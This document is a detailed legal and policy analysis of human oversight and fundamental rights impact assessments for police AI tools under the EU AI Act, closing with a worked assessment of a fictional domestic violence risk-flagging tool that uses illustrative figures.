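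For the same reason, a force cannot make up for a poor tool by telling officers to override it more. Green advises improving a tool that needs frequent overrides and, if that fails, no longer using it.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways an authority could check compliance, a checklist and an experiment. Sample checklist items include whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. A checklist takes few resources and would identify a force that had trained nobody. But the force in the example could satisfy all three items even though its officer had no way to see the dropped charges.

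Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that authorities can observe whether a force has assigned and trained someone to supervise a system, but that this is a poor guide to whether that person can correct it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks regulators can verify this ability no better than customers can. That is too pessimistic, since an authority can ask for an experiment.

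In such an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded which wrong outputs the overseers noticed and whether they overrode them correctly. Researchers could also compare two screens or two types of training. Green proposes testing members of the public first, because such studies are quick and cheap, then practitioners, and continuing to monitor the tool once it is in use.

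Realistic tests take a lot of officers' time. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, as in the example above, a realistic test with 20 errors needs 400 cases, which would take one officer almost 27 hours at four minutes each. If the officer caught 16 of the 20 errors, the estimated hit rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. Spreading 2,000 cases with 100 errors across a group of officers would, at the same hit rate, narrow the range to about 71 to 87 per cent. The force would then know how well its arrangement worked, but not which officers were good at catching errors. It might also have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff, and results from a custody suite may not apply to a control room.

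Experiments also need a correct answer to compare with the overseer's, but *How to Test for Compliance* warns that there may not be one. A system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so two competent testers could disagree about whether an officer should have overridden a score. And if police detain someone after a prediction about them, testers cannot observe whether it would have come true.

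A force can partly avoid this problem by testing whether officers catch errors in the facts instead of the prediction. There is a correct answer to whether a court convicted the man, or whether two photographs show the same person. A tester could take old case files, change a dropped charge into a conviction in some of them, and count how many of the resulting scores officers reject. This would not show whether the score predicts reoffending well or treats groups fairly. The provider and the force would have to examine that across many cases.

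*How to Test for Compliance* suggests combining the two approaches by running an experiment where a checklist leaves doubt. For police tools that can lead to someone's detention, experiments should probably be the norm, because the harm is serious and a checklist cannot show whether officers notice errors. Whichever approach an authority chooses, it should set the standard for passing before the test. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a force could argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

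### Measures for a police force

Asking officers to judge a case before they see the output has the best support. Sterz and colleagues explain that a high score acts as an anchor and draws attention to whatever agrees with it. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved how people worked with algorithms. The effect is only partial, and people like such systems less. The custody officer would have to read the file first, which takes time, but might then notice that the charges were dropped.

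There is good evidence for using planted test cases in training. Sterz and colleagues cite research which found that people who have encountered a system's errors get better at finding them later. In image searches, though, planted targets mainly helped people find similar targets, so a force should plant several types of error. It should also keep planted errors out of live work, as AESIA advises.

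There is less evidence on whether requiring written reasons helps. Feeling accountable can make people more attentive, but also more stressed. Sterz and colleagues warn that officers who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. Green includes written justification and supervisor approval among the practices that still need evaluation.

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance over critical checking, and an officer with no time cannot open the file. These are reasons to limit workload, but experiments disagree about how much time pressure matters, and none of this research provides a safe number of cases per shift. In custody cases, postponing decisions until the day shift would relieve a tired officer but could keep the suspect detained longer, so having a second, rested officer on call may be better.

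The case for rotation rests mostly on inference. People are bad at long periods of passive monitoring, so changing tasks during a shift should help. Regularly assessing some cases without the software could also protect skills that officers might otherwise lose, and would show the force how well they do alone. But if officers change posts often, for example every three months, the team keeps losing what departing officers have learned about the tool's faults.

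Feedback on outcomes helps only if the outcomes are informative. Gaube and colleagues recommend feedback to help overseers interpret what they see, and link a lack of it to a loss of expertise. If a man is detained overnight, the fact that he committed no offence that night doesn't show whether the score was right. The officer does learn something definite if told a week later that two of the "convictions" were dropped charges.

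Article 26 lets a police force adopt versions of all six measures, as long as it follows the provider's instructions. Some work much better if the provider helps.

| Measure | What the force can do itself | What the provider could add |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Have a colleague hold back the score until the officer has recorded a view | A screen that hides the score until then |
| Planted cases | Use altered copies of old files in training | A test mode separate from live records |
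| Written reasons | Ask for a short reason for every decision | A field that stores the reason with the score |
| Workload limits | Cap cases per shift and provide a second officer on call | A realistic checking time in the instructions |
| Rotation | Alternate monitoring with other work and some unaided assessments | A way to switch the score off for selected cases |
| Feedback | Tell officers when a court or records check reveals an error | Logs that show which data produced each score |

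A force with little money should start by having officers make their own judgment before they see the tool's output, and by running a small test on files with planted errors. If officers still miss most of the errors after training, with enough time and a clear view of the record, more supervision of those officers is unlikely to help. The force would then have reason to think the tool endangers suspects' rights even when staff use it as instructed, and Article 26 would require it to stop using the tool and report the problem.

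## What the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a police force to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before it starts using a tool. The assessment covers rights such as liberty, privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial. If the force tests the people overseeing the tool only once it is in use, it may already have exposed suspects to errors that nobody catches. The force, as deployer, has to write the assessment because the harm depends on things the provider cannot know, such as whose photographs the force keeps and what its officers do with a match.

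Suppose the force in the burglary example is still deciding whether to buy face search software. The force plans to run 3,000 searches a year against 200,000 custody photographs, and each search will return ten faces.

### Who must assess, and when

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 27(1) applies to bodies governed by public law, private entities that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must assess every high-risk system listed in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, so the duty covers all the police uses in points 1 and 6.

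Article 5 requires police to complete the Article 27 assessment before they use live facial recognition, so the legislators clearly thought that Article 27 could apply to police. A national police force that belongs to an interior ministry would therefore have a weak argument that it is not a "body governed by public law", even though EU procurement law uses that phrase for institutions separate from the state itself.

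The European Commission's *Recital 96* names the administration of justice among the areas in which private companies may provide public services. A private laboratory that uses AI to authenticate evidence for the police would therefore probably need its own assessment. If several forces share one national system, each force that uses it under its own authority is a deployer and needs its own assessment, though it may be able to reuse another force's work.

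The force must finish the assessment "prior to deploying" the system, but Article 27 does not specify how long before. The force could therefore complete it the day before launch, when it would already have signed the contract and trained its staff, and would have a strong incentive to find no serious problem. An assessment written before the tender is more useful, since the force can ask suppliers for missing information while they still want the sale. A pilot with real suspects probably counts as a first use, because the Act's exclusion for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

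### The six parts of the assessment

Point (a) requires a description of the force's processes in which it will use the system "in line with its intended purpose". The force would have to write down who may request a search, who compares the faces, who receives the result and what an officer may do with it. If the supplier sells the software only for generating leads, a process that goes straight from a match to an arrest falls outside that purpose. The description also has to match what officers really do. If investigators can photograph the candidate list with their phones and send it to a patrol, a description that covers only the official process is inaccurate.

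Under point (b), the force states how long and how often it intends to use the system. The scale of any harm depends on both. If a force runs 3,000 searches a year and each returns ten faces, the candidate lists have 30,000 places. Even if every list includes the person police are looking for, other people fill 27,000 of those places. If the force planned 3,000 searches but ran 12,000, that number would quadruple without any change to the software.

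Point (c) requires the force to name the categories of people and groups likely to be affected "in the specific context". These include suspects, but also everyone in the database, who are all affected slightly because each search compares the still with all 200,000 photographs. Acquitted people whose photographs the force kept should have their own entry. The force should also consider effects on groups. If it has arrested members of one ethnic group more often than others, its members will make up a larger share of the database and appear on more lists, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

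Under point (d), the force must identify the specific risks of harm to each category. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so the force would have to estimate how often a search might lead officers to the wrong person, and consider whether that person would be questioned at the door or held overnight in a cell. An entry such as "possible misidentification" is not enough because it gives neither probability nor severity. Point (d) refers only to harm, but Article 27(1) opens by requiring an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights. The force should therefore connect overnight detention with the right to liberty, and any difference in error rates between groups with the right to equal treatment.

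Point (e) requires the force to describe how it will implement the human oversight measures in the provider's instructions for use. For face searches, the force would explain who checks each match, what they see and how much time they have. If national law exempts the force from the two-person rule, it should state in the assessment that only one person checks each match.

The wording of point (e) requires only a description of the measures, not proof that they work. A force could truthfully write that two trained officers confirm every match, without knowing how many false matches they accept. But it would then struggle to answer point (d). Suppose the right person is missing from half of the 3,000 lists. If the two checkers wrongly agree on a face in 4 per cent of those 1,500 cases, officers will follow up 60 wrong matches a year. At 20 per cent, they will follow up 300. The force cannot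 estimate the risk without some idea of which rate is closer, and passport officers' poor results in face-matching tests are a reason not to assume the lower one. Together, points (d) and (e) are a strong reason to test overseers before the first search, although neither expressly requires it.

The last part, point (f), covers what the force will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. After a wrongful arrest, someone needs the power to halt the searches, and someone has to remove the match from the case file and check whether the same fault affected other cases. These steps all come after the harm, and apart from describing human oversight, the force does not expressly have to explain under Article 27 how it will prevent harm, for example by deleting the photographs of people it never charged or by ruling out arrests based on a match alone.

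Complaint mechanisms help only people who know they have something to complain about. The Act generally requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, it refers instead to Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets national law delay or restrict information to protect an investigation. A man questioned by police after a false match may assume that a neighbour named him. Under point (f), the force could promise to tell such people about the search once secrecy is no longer necessary.

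### What only the provider knows

Point (d) requires the force to take account of the information the provider supplies under Article 13. The force knows its database and officers, but it usually does not know how much the software's accuracy falls when a face is dark or turned away, or whether the software misidentifies older women more often than young men. To measure this, the force would need many images of people whose identities it already knew.

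If the provider's instructions contain a single accuracy figure based on passport photographs, the force's estimate for stills from driveway cameras will be a guess. Article 27 requires the force to take the provider's information into account but has no rule for when that information is insufficient. In *Bridges*, a supplier's secrecy did not excuse the police, so a careful force would ask the provider for more information, run its own test or buy a different product.

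Weak instructions also weaken point (e). If the provider specifies only that "a trained user should review results", a force can describe just that and match the wording. Its own duties to its overseers under Article 26 would still apply, so it would be sensible to describe how it meets those too.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but this work covers the product as sold to any customer. The provider cannot foresee, for example, that one police force keeps photographs of acquitted people for twenty years, so its risk management cannot replace the FRIA.

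### Reusing, updating and sending in the assessment

The duty applies to the first use of the system. Article 27(2) lets a deployer "in similar cases" rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment that the provider has carried out. The Act does not define "similar". Two forces with the same software may have different databases, and one may use two checkers where the other uses one. One force could reasonably reuse the other's findings about error rates in poor light, but it would have to write its own account of the people affected and of what happens after a match. A provider's assessment is even less likely to cover those points.

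If the deployer "considers" that any of the six parts has changed or is out of date, it must take the necessary steps to update the information. Because this duty depends on the police force's own view, a force that never reviews its assessment may never have to update it. A new algorithm, a larger database or fewer checkers should prompt a review. An annual review would be a simple safeguard, though Article 27 does not require one.

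Once the force has performed the assessment, it must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed template. The force does not need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply before it starts searching, and Article 27 sets no deadline for a reply. The Act leaves open whether the force must send later updates. Without them, the authority could still hold a description of 3,000 searches a year and two checkers long after both had changed.

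Article 46(1) lets an authority allow a system onto the market before the usual conformity checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In that case, deployers may be exempt from the duty to notify, but they must still carry out the assessment.

### How it differs from a data protection impact assessment

Police forces already carry out a similar assessment. Article 27 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing personal data is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A search of 200,000 faces would almost certainly require one.

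| | DPIA, Law Enforcement Directive | FRIA, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk | First use of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Main concern | People whose data the force processes | All people and groups likely to be affected |
| Required contents | At least a description of the processing, the risks, and measures to address them and protect the data | The six parts in points (a) to (f) |
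| Role of the authority | The force must consult it before processing in certain high-risk cases | The force notifies it of the results |

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) overlap considerably. Both describe what the force will do and what could go wrong, and a good DPIA for face searches would already deal with false matches, retention periods and access to the database. The DPIA may be stricter than the FRIA on two points. It must include measures that address the risks, and if the remaining risk is high, the force must consult the data protection authority beforehand and may receive written advice.

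The FRIA considers a wider range of people who could be harmed. When Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false facial recognition match, his daughters watched. The search had not processed their data, so an assessment centred on data protection could easily have left them out, although the Directive does mention the interests of "other persons concerned". The FRIA also adds explicit descriptions of human oversight, the intended frequency of use and the arrangements for complaints.

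Article 27(4) of the AI Act sets out how the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) relates to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and the July 2026 amendment changed this. *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints both the new and old wording. Under the old text, which the European Commission's *Article 27* still has, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of Article 27's obligations. This did not make clear whether a police force had to write the same passage twice. Under the new text, the force may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

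Cross-referencing the DPIA saves work, but the assessment must still cover all six parts. The force can cross-reference only where the DPIA already meets the obligation. If the DPIA rates the risk as low because the force holds every photograph lawfully, citing that page does not cover the risk to people who merely resemble a burglar. A cross-reference is of little use to an authority that does not have the DPIA, so the force should attach the pages it relies on.

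The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) welcomed simpler regulation in general, but not at the expense of fundamental rights. The new paragraph meets that condition if police forces use it to avoid duplication between the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but not if they treat a finished DPIA as a finished FRIA.

### The draft template of November 2026

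On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published drafts of the template that Article 27(5) requires and of an explanatory notice. Its AI Office developed the template with input from FRA. The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so a police force will work through the same six parts. The notice explains who must carry out an assessment and when, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties.

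Both texts are drafts and are open for comments until 15 January 2027, less than eleven months before the duty begins on 2 December 2027. The European Commission also invited deployers to apply by 4 December 2026 to test the template on one of their own systems. If too many applied, it planned to choose a balanced mix of sectors, sizes and member states. The final version will also be available as an online tool.

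Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. Article 27(5) describes it only as a way to "facilitate" compliance, but Article 27(3) requires deployers to submit it when they notify the authority, which supports the Commission's position that its use is mandatory. How much work the duty involves will depend largely on the template's questions. Many forces would answer "Describe your human oversight measures" in two sentences, but to explain how they know that their overseers notice errors, they would have to find out or admit that they don't know.

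However, the AI Office's template cannot expand the legal duty, because a questionnaire does not amend the Act. A police force that left a question blank could argue that the question went beyond the six parts. A question about how well overseers perform would be fairly safe from this objection, because the answer affects the probability of harm under point (d).

That objection applies more strongly to consultation with the people affected. Recital 96 suggests that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but Article 27 does not mention them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards and calls for active participation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human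 rights institutions, asked for guidance on how to carry out an assessment and for meaningful public consultation on the template itself.

When a police force consults outsiders, it cannot discuss a current investigation, but it can discuss which photographs it keeps and what happens after a false match. A defence lawyer or youth worker might point out a category of people that the force had missed, which would improve its answer to point (c).

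### The condition for live facial recognition

Article 5(2) gives the FRIA more force than Article 27 does, because it makes police use of live facial recognition in public places illegal without one. A court or independent authority may authorise the use only if the police force has completed a FRIA "as provided for in Article 27" and registered the system in the EU database.

In urgent cases, police may start using the system before they apply for authorisation and register it, but Article 5 contains no such exception for the FRIA. A force that might want to use live cameras to search for an abducted child therefore has to write the assessment in advance. It would then need to check whether an assessment written for missing children also fits a terrorist threat at a stadium, where the cameras would scan a different crowd.

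Article 27 will begin to apply 34 months after Article 5 did. In its announcement of the template, the European Commission says the general duty starts in December 2027, but that date does not settle what Article 5 requires in the meantime.

On the better reading, a force that wants to use live recognition today needs a FRIA, even though Article 27 does not apply yet. A force could argue that the condition is suspended until then because it cannot complete the assessment. This is unconvincing because the condition is part of an exception to a ban, so if the force cannot meet it, the natural result is that the ban continues to apply. A force can also meet the condition now by answering the six questions in Article 27(1), and Article 5's reference to Article 27 makes sense as a description of what the assessment must contain.

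The force would have to write the assessment before the template is final and before the provider has to supply the Article 13 information on which points (d) and (e) depend. It would therefore need to obtain error rates and instructions through its contract. Since live recognition also requires a national law, a member state could remove the doubt by including in that law the duty to assess and a duty on suppliers to cooperate.

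### Does the force have to judge whether the use is justified?

The largest dispute about Article 27 is whether the force must only describe the risks it has listed or also judge whether the searches are necessary and proportionate. Searches are necessary if no milder method would work, and proportionate if the benefit justifies the harm. A force that took this judgment seriously would sometimes have to conclude that it should not use the system.

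*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) treats the FRIA as a full risk assessment and sets out the building blocks of a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which is written for EU-funded researchers and is expressly not official guidance, divides the assessment into stages. The assessor plans the assessment, defines its scope and identifies the risks, then analyses and manages them.

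The Act supports the first half of this method well. Planning and scope correspond roughly to points (a) to (c), and the definition of risk means that the force must consider how likely and how severe each harm is. The Act gives less support for managing risks. Point (e) covers oversight and point (f) covers the response after harm occurs, but neither requires the force to reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

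The drafting history suggests that this was deliberate. According to A&O Shearman, the European Parliament's version of June 2023 also required detailed plans to mitigate the risks and an account of harm to marginalised or vulnerable groups. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. The final text contains neither the mitigation plan nor the duty to refrain. Mantelero's method is a good way to carry out a FRIA, but a force could therefore omit its later steps and still reasonably claim to comply with Article 27.

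The six parts also omit information needed to judge proportionality. A force must describe the risks of harm but not the expected benefits or the alternatives, so it could complete all six parts without estimating how many burglaries the searches would solve. The legislators did include such a test for live recognition in Article 5(2). Police must consider the harm that would result if they did not use the system, as well as the consequences of its use for everyone's rights. The authority that decides on the request must then be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate.

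The EU law scholar Eduardo Gill-Pedro reads Article 27 as a minimum that member states may exceed. If he is right, a national parliament could require the FRIA to include a judgement of proportionality even if the Act does not. The wording of Article 27 gives this reading little support. A DPIA under the Law Enforcement Directive must contain "at least" certain elements, whereas the FRIA is an assessment "consisting of" six parts, which sounds like a complete list. The Act expressly allows stricter national laws on remote biometric identification and on the protection of workers, but Article 27 has no such clause. According to its first recital, the Act is also meant to prevent member states from restricting the use of AI unless it explicitly authorises them to.

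Gill-Pedro's conclusion nevertheless holds for most police systems, because states have other ways to require a stricter assessment. Police AI still needs a legal basis in other law, so a state can make its permission conditional on such an assessment. The Law Enforcement Directive lets states adopt higher safeguards than its own, and the AI Act leaves that Directive intact. A government can also instruct its police to answer more questions before they buy software. The objection from the first recital is stronger when a state imposes extra duties on a private company.

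Even without a stricter national law, a police force that completes the FRIA must still meet the legal requirement of necessity. The Law Enforcement Directive allows police to process biometric data for identification only where this is "strictly necessary", and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on rights only if they are necessary and proportionate. These rules can make a use unlawful however carefully the force has described its risks. Neither the required contents of the FRIA nor the Directive's list for a DPIA expressly includes necessity, although the GDPR's list for a DPIA does. A force could therefore complete both documents without recording why it needs the system.

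The combined *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, closes this gap with a section on necessity and proportionality in its DPIA part. A force that keeps the two documents separate could add the same questions to its FRIA. For the burglary searches, the force would have to explain why officers who know the area could not identify the man from the still, and why a search that failed to identify him needs photographs of people no court has convicted.

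## An impact assessment worked through for a domestic violence risk tool

A police force that answers all six parts of Article 27 still has to decide how serious each risk is, and the Act provides no scale for this. Several organisations have published methods that include a scale. These methods share most of their steps, but assessors who use them can rate the same tool quite differently.

### How the methods rate risk

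ALIGNER, an EU-funded research project, designed its method specifically for police. As Casaburo and Marsh (2024) describe it, a team of legal, technical and operational staff assesses one system for one purpose or for connected purposes. The team works through lists of possible problems under four headings: fair trial and the presumption of innocence, equality, freedom of expression, and private life and data protection. Where possible, the designers worded each problem as something the system lacks. People filling in forms tend to agree with what they read, so with this wording a team that agrees too readily admits a problem instead of denying it.

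The team rates each problem's impact on a five-level scale from "insignificant" to "extreme", and its likelihood on a five-level scale from "rare" to "almost certain". A grid converts the two ratings into a low, limited, serious or critical risk. On a second form, the team records its safeguards, who is responsible for them and when they are due, and then rates the remaining risk on the same grid.

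The Catalan data protection authority's model breaks likelihood and severity down further. DPD en xarxa's combined DPIA-FRIA template has separate tables for a harm's probability and people's exposure to it, and for its gravity and the effort needed to reverse it. Reversibility matters in police work because detention, unlike a police record, cannot be undone. According to the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025), the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted its model.

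Under Mantelero's May 2026 ethics note for the European Commission, assessors consider each right separately. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without using numeric scores or averaging across rights. Mantelero also led the Catalan project, according to *FRIA model* (2025), so the note and the Catalan model are not independent of each other.

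*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the civil society organisation ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities and has five phases. ECNL calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist "inherently dangerous" and wants the assessment to inform the decision to deploy a system, not to justify it afterwards. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a shorter, four-step method: describe the system, identify the people affected, assess and reduce the harm to their rights, and decide whether the remaining interference is necessary and proportionate.

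The methods differ most on which rights to examine. ALIGNER's four headings suit a tool that watches or scores suspects, but they omit the right to life. A team assessing a domestic violence tool could complete both forms without considering the woman the software wrongly rates as safe. FRA wants every assessment to cover privacy, equality and access to a remedy, and leaves the assessor to add other rights. Its own list for law enforcement also omits the right to life, although one of the tools it studied predicts self-harm and violence among prisoners. A force should therefore go through the whole EU Charter of Fundamental Rights before it picks a template.

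They also differ on when to rate a risk. ALIGNER's team rates it before and after adding safeguards, whereas FRA's questions concern the risk that remains "in the light of the mitigation measures taken". Two ratings are better for police tools because so many of the safeguards consist of officers checking output. If those checks don't work, the first rating shows how high the risk is without them.

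ALIGNER's forms end with a level of remaining risk for each problem. In FRA's last step, the assessor must also weigh the risks against the benefits and consider ways of reaching the same goal without AI. The fictional police force in the example below rates the risk to each right on four levels, before and after safeguards, and then completes FRA's last step.

### The tool and its test results

The force receives 10,000 reports a year from women who say a partner or former partner has been violent. For simplicity, we assume each report comes from a different woman. A supplier offers software that reads the officer's form and the police records on both people, and flags some reports as urgent. Unlike VioGén, it has only two outcomes, a flag or no flag.

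Before buying the software, the force runs it on last year's reports. A severe assault followed 200 of them. The software flags 1,500 reports, including 130 of those 200, so it finds 65 per cent of the women who were later severely assaulted (130 ÷ 200). A severe assault followed 8.7 per cent of the reports it flags (130 ÷ 1,500).

| | Reports | Severe assaults | Flagged | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
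| Group A: women born in the country | 8,000 | 150 | 105 | 45 | 70% |
| Group B: women born abroad | 2,000 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 130 | 70 | 65% |

Severe assaults followed only 8.7 per cent of the flagged reports, but that is more than four times the 2 per cent rate across all reports. If the force had picked 1,500 reports at random, it would have found about 30 of the 200 women who were severely assaulted, not 130. Some of the other 1,370 flagged women may have escaped an assault only because officers protected them. Whether one correct flag in twelve is good enough depends on what the force does with a flag. It may be enough to justify a phone call and an offer of help, but not locking someone up.

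The gap of 20 percentage points between the groups is probably real. If the software worked equally well for both, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred tests. The size of the gap is much less certain because group B had only 50 assaults. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

The supplier could present the same results as fair. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 flags concern group B. Then 8.3 per cent of flags are right in group B (25 ÷ 300) and 8.8 per cent in group A (105 ÷ 1,200), so a flag is almost equally likely to be right in either group. The software still misses half the assaulted women in group B. The force should give these missed women more weight than the similar accuracy of the flags, because the worst harm comes from a missing flag.

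### Points (a) to (c): the process, its scale and the people affected

For point (a), the force describes what happens after a report. The officer interviews the woman, completes the form and records whether the case is urgent before the screen shows whether the software has flagged it. If the officer records the case as urgent or the software flags it, a specialist phones the woman within 24 hours, on a number she has said is safe, and offers a visit, an alarm or a place in a shelter. Every other woman still receives the standard protection. Officers may not use the flag as a reason to arrest anyone, and the force does not send it to the prosecutor.

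For point (b), the force states that it plans to use the software on every report for twelve months, which means 10,000 uses and about 1,500 flags. If each flag takes a specialist three hours, the force needs 4,500 hours of work, or about three full-time specialists. If it has only one specialist, two-thirds of the flagged women will not get their call on time, and the description under point (a) will be false from the start.

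For point (c), the force lists the women who report and the men they accuse as people affected. It also lists children in the household, because the form contains information about them and they may witness an assault the tool fails to predict. It lists women born abroad separately because of the test results. It adds women whose cases an officer considers urgent but the tool does not flag, since they will compete with the 1,500 flagged women for the same specialists.

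### Point (d): rating the rights on each side

Officers working alone would also have missed some of the 70 assaults, so not all of them are due to the software. The force therefore needs to know how well officers identify women in urgent danger without it. Suppose that last year, in each group, officers judged 60 per cent of the women who were later assaulted to be in urgent danger. Suppose also that once the software is in use, officers change their minds about half the women they had identified but the software does not flag.

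| Women later assaulted | Group A (150) | Group B (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone pick out | 90 | 30 |
| The software adds | 29 | 5 |
| Officers drop because there is no flag | 7 | 5 |
| Picked out in the end | 112 | 30 |

In this example the software helps the force find 22 more women, all of them in group A. The number found in group B stays the same, because officers drop as many women from that group as the software adds. A force that looked only at the total would call the tool a success and miss the difference between the groups.

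The ratings below show the likelihood of each harm over a full year of use, before and after the safeguards under point (e). Those safeguards do little to change how severe a harm would be.

| Right | Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood before safeguards | Likelihood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | An officer drops an urgent case because there is no flag, and the man attacks the woman | Very high | High | Medium |
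| Equality | Women born abroad get less benefit from the tool, or none | Very high | Very high | High |
| Private life | The software combines sensitive records on the woman, the man and their children; specialists contact women who do not want it | Medium | Very high | Very high |
| Liberty of the accused | Officers treat a flag as evidence and arrest or detain a man because of it | High | Medium | Low |

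The right to life counts both for and against using the software. A woman it fails to flag may lose protection, but refusing to use it would leave the 34 women whom only the software identified without urgent help. The assessment should also cover the accused man's liberty, because a flag about a woman is also a prediction about a named man. If officers used the flag to decide whether to arrest him, the force would have to consider Article 5's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone.

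These ratings show why averaging across rights is a bad idea. If the force numbered the levels from 1 to 4 and multiplied likelihood by severity, the scores before safeguards would be 12 for life, 16 for equality, 8 for private life and 6 for liberty. The average would be 10.5 out of 16. Adding four rights that the software barely affects, each with a score of 1, would lower the average to 5.75 without making any woman safer.

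### Point (e): oversight measures

The most important safeguard is a rule that a case an officer has recorded as urgent stays urgent even if the tool does not flag it. In the example, officers would then no longer drop the 7 women in group A and the 5 in group B. The force would pick out 119 of 150 women in group A (79 per cent) and 35 of 50 in group B (70 per cent), instead of 112 and 30. These figures assume that officers keep judging cases for themselves. An officer who expects the software to find the urgent cases may stop recording any, so the force tests officers on old case files before the launch and checks each month how many cases they mark as urgent.

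Overseers must also be able to reject a flag. A specialist may do so only after speaking to the woman, who often knows things the form leaves out, and writing down a reason. For group B, the force pays for professional interpreters and has officers ask about violence the woman never reported, which is missing from police records.

Random checks of unflagged reports would find few missed cases. Severe assaults followed 70 of the 8,500 unflagged reports, so a reviewer who read 100 of them would find fewer than one such case on average. The force instead reviews every severe assault that follows a report, about four a week. In each case, the reviewer looks at what the officer thought, what the software showed and what protection the woman received.

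### Point (f): complaints and a stopping rule

The specialist tells each woman whether the software flagged her case and whom to contact if she disagrees. The accused man may learn of the flag only later. The head of victim protection, rather than the project manager, has the power to suspend the software, because someone who has spent two years introducing it would find it harder to suspend.

Successful prevention could trigger a rule that suspends the software if it flags less than, say, 55 per cent of the women who are later assaulted. If the specialists prevented half of the 130 assaults on flagged women, the share flagged would drop from 65 to 48 per cent (65 ÷ 135).

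The force therefore counts assaults on women whom neither the officer nor the software picked out, since urgent protection cannot distort that number. In group B, it expects about 15 a year if officers keep using their own judgement (50 − 35) and 25 if they simply follow the software. It will suspend the arrangement if it counts ten or more in any fixed six-month period. If assaults happen independently of each other, this rule has about an 80 per cent chance of triggering a suspension within six months when officers simply follow the software, and a 22 per cent chance when the arrangement works as planned. A limit of eleven would reduce these chances to 70 and 14 per cent.

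The force accepts the risk of a needless suspension because officers can work as they did before. It also suspends the software immediately if a review shows that an officer withheld protection because there was no flag, or arrested someone because there was one.

### A decision the force could defend

The force might write:

> We will use the software for twelve months, only to offer women additional protection. On last year's reports, it missed 70 of the 200 women who were later severely assaulted, including half of those born abroad. We accept this only because an officer's own concern is enough to give a woman urgent protection. We will not start until three specialists are in post and a test has shown that officers keep to their own assessments when the software raises no flag. The head of victim protection will suspend the software if, in any six-month period, ten women born abroad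 are severely assaulted after both the officer and the software missed them.

The force could defend this decision because it has stated the errors, explained why it accepts them and committed to a limit before anyone knows the results. Another careful assessor could still reject the decision.

The disagreement might start with likelihood. Of the 10,000 reports, 70 (0.7 per cent) are from women whom the software misses and who are later assaulted. On ALIGNER's scale, an assessor considering a single report could call this "rare", while one considering the whole year would call it "almost certain". The Catalan template splits likelihood into probability and exposure, which at least makes both assessors show which they mean. ALIGNER's top two levels are also hard to tell apart, since a harm is "likely" if it "will probably occur in most or many circumstances" and "almost certain" if it "will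 occur in many or most circumstances".

The disagreement about equality is harder, because better data would not settle it. Officers alone identified 60 per cent of the assaulted women in both groups. With the software and the safeguards, the figure rises to 79 per cent for group A and 70 per cent for group B, the women born abroad. Both groups are better off, but there is now a nine-point gap between them. One assessor would say that rejecting the software over this gap abandons 34 women and helps nobody. Another would say that a public service may not introduce a benefit that it knows works less well for women born abroad, at least until the supplier has tried to fix it. A lower threshold for group B might close the gap, but the force would then need a legal justification for treating women differently because of their origin.

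Assessors may also disagree about what to compare the software with. The 4,500 hours that specialists spend on flagged cases could instead give officers 27 more minutes with each of the 10,000 women. If longer interviews revealed as much danger as the software does, the force would struggle to call the software necessary. The force cannot learn whether they would from the test on old reports, so it could try longer interviews at one station before it signs the contract.

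The decision to keep the flag from prosecutors can also be challenged. A judge ruling on a protection order may want every available warning, and judges in Spain do receive the police rating. But a judge who reads "urgent" may not realise that 91 per cent of such flags were not followed by a severe assault. The force could send the facts behind a flag, such as a recent threat with a knife, without the flag.

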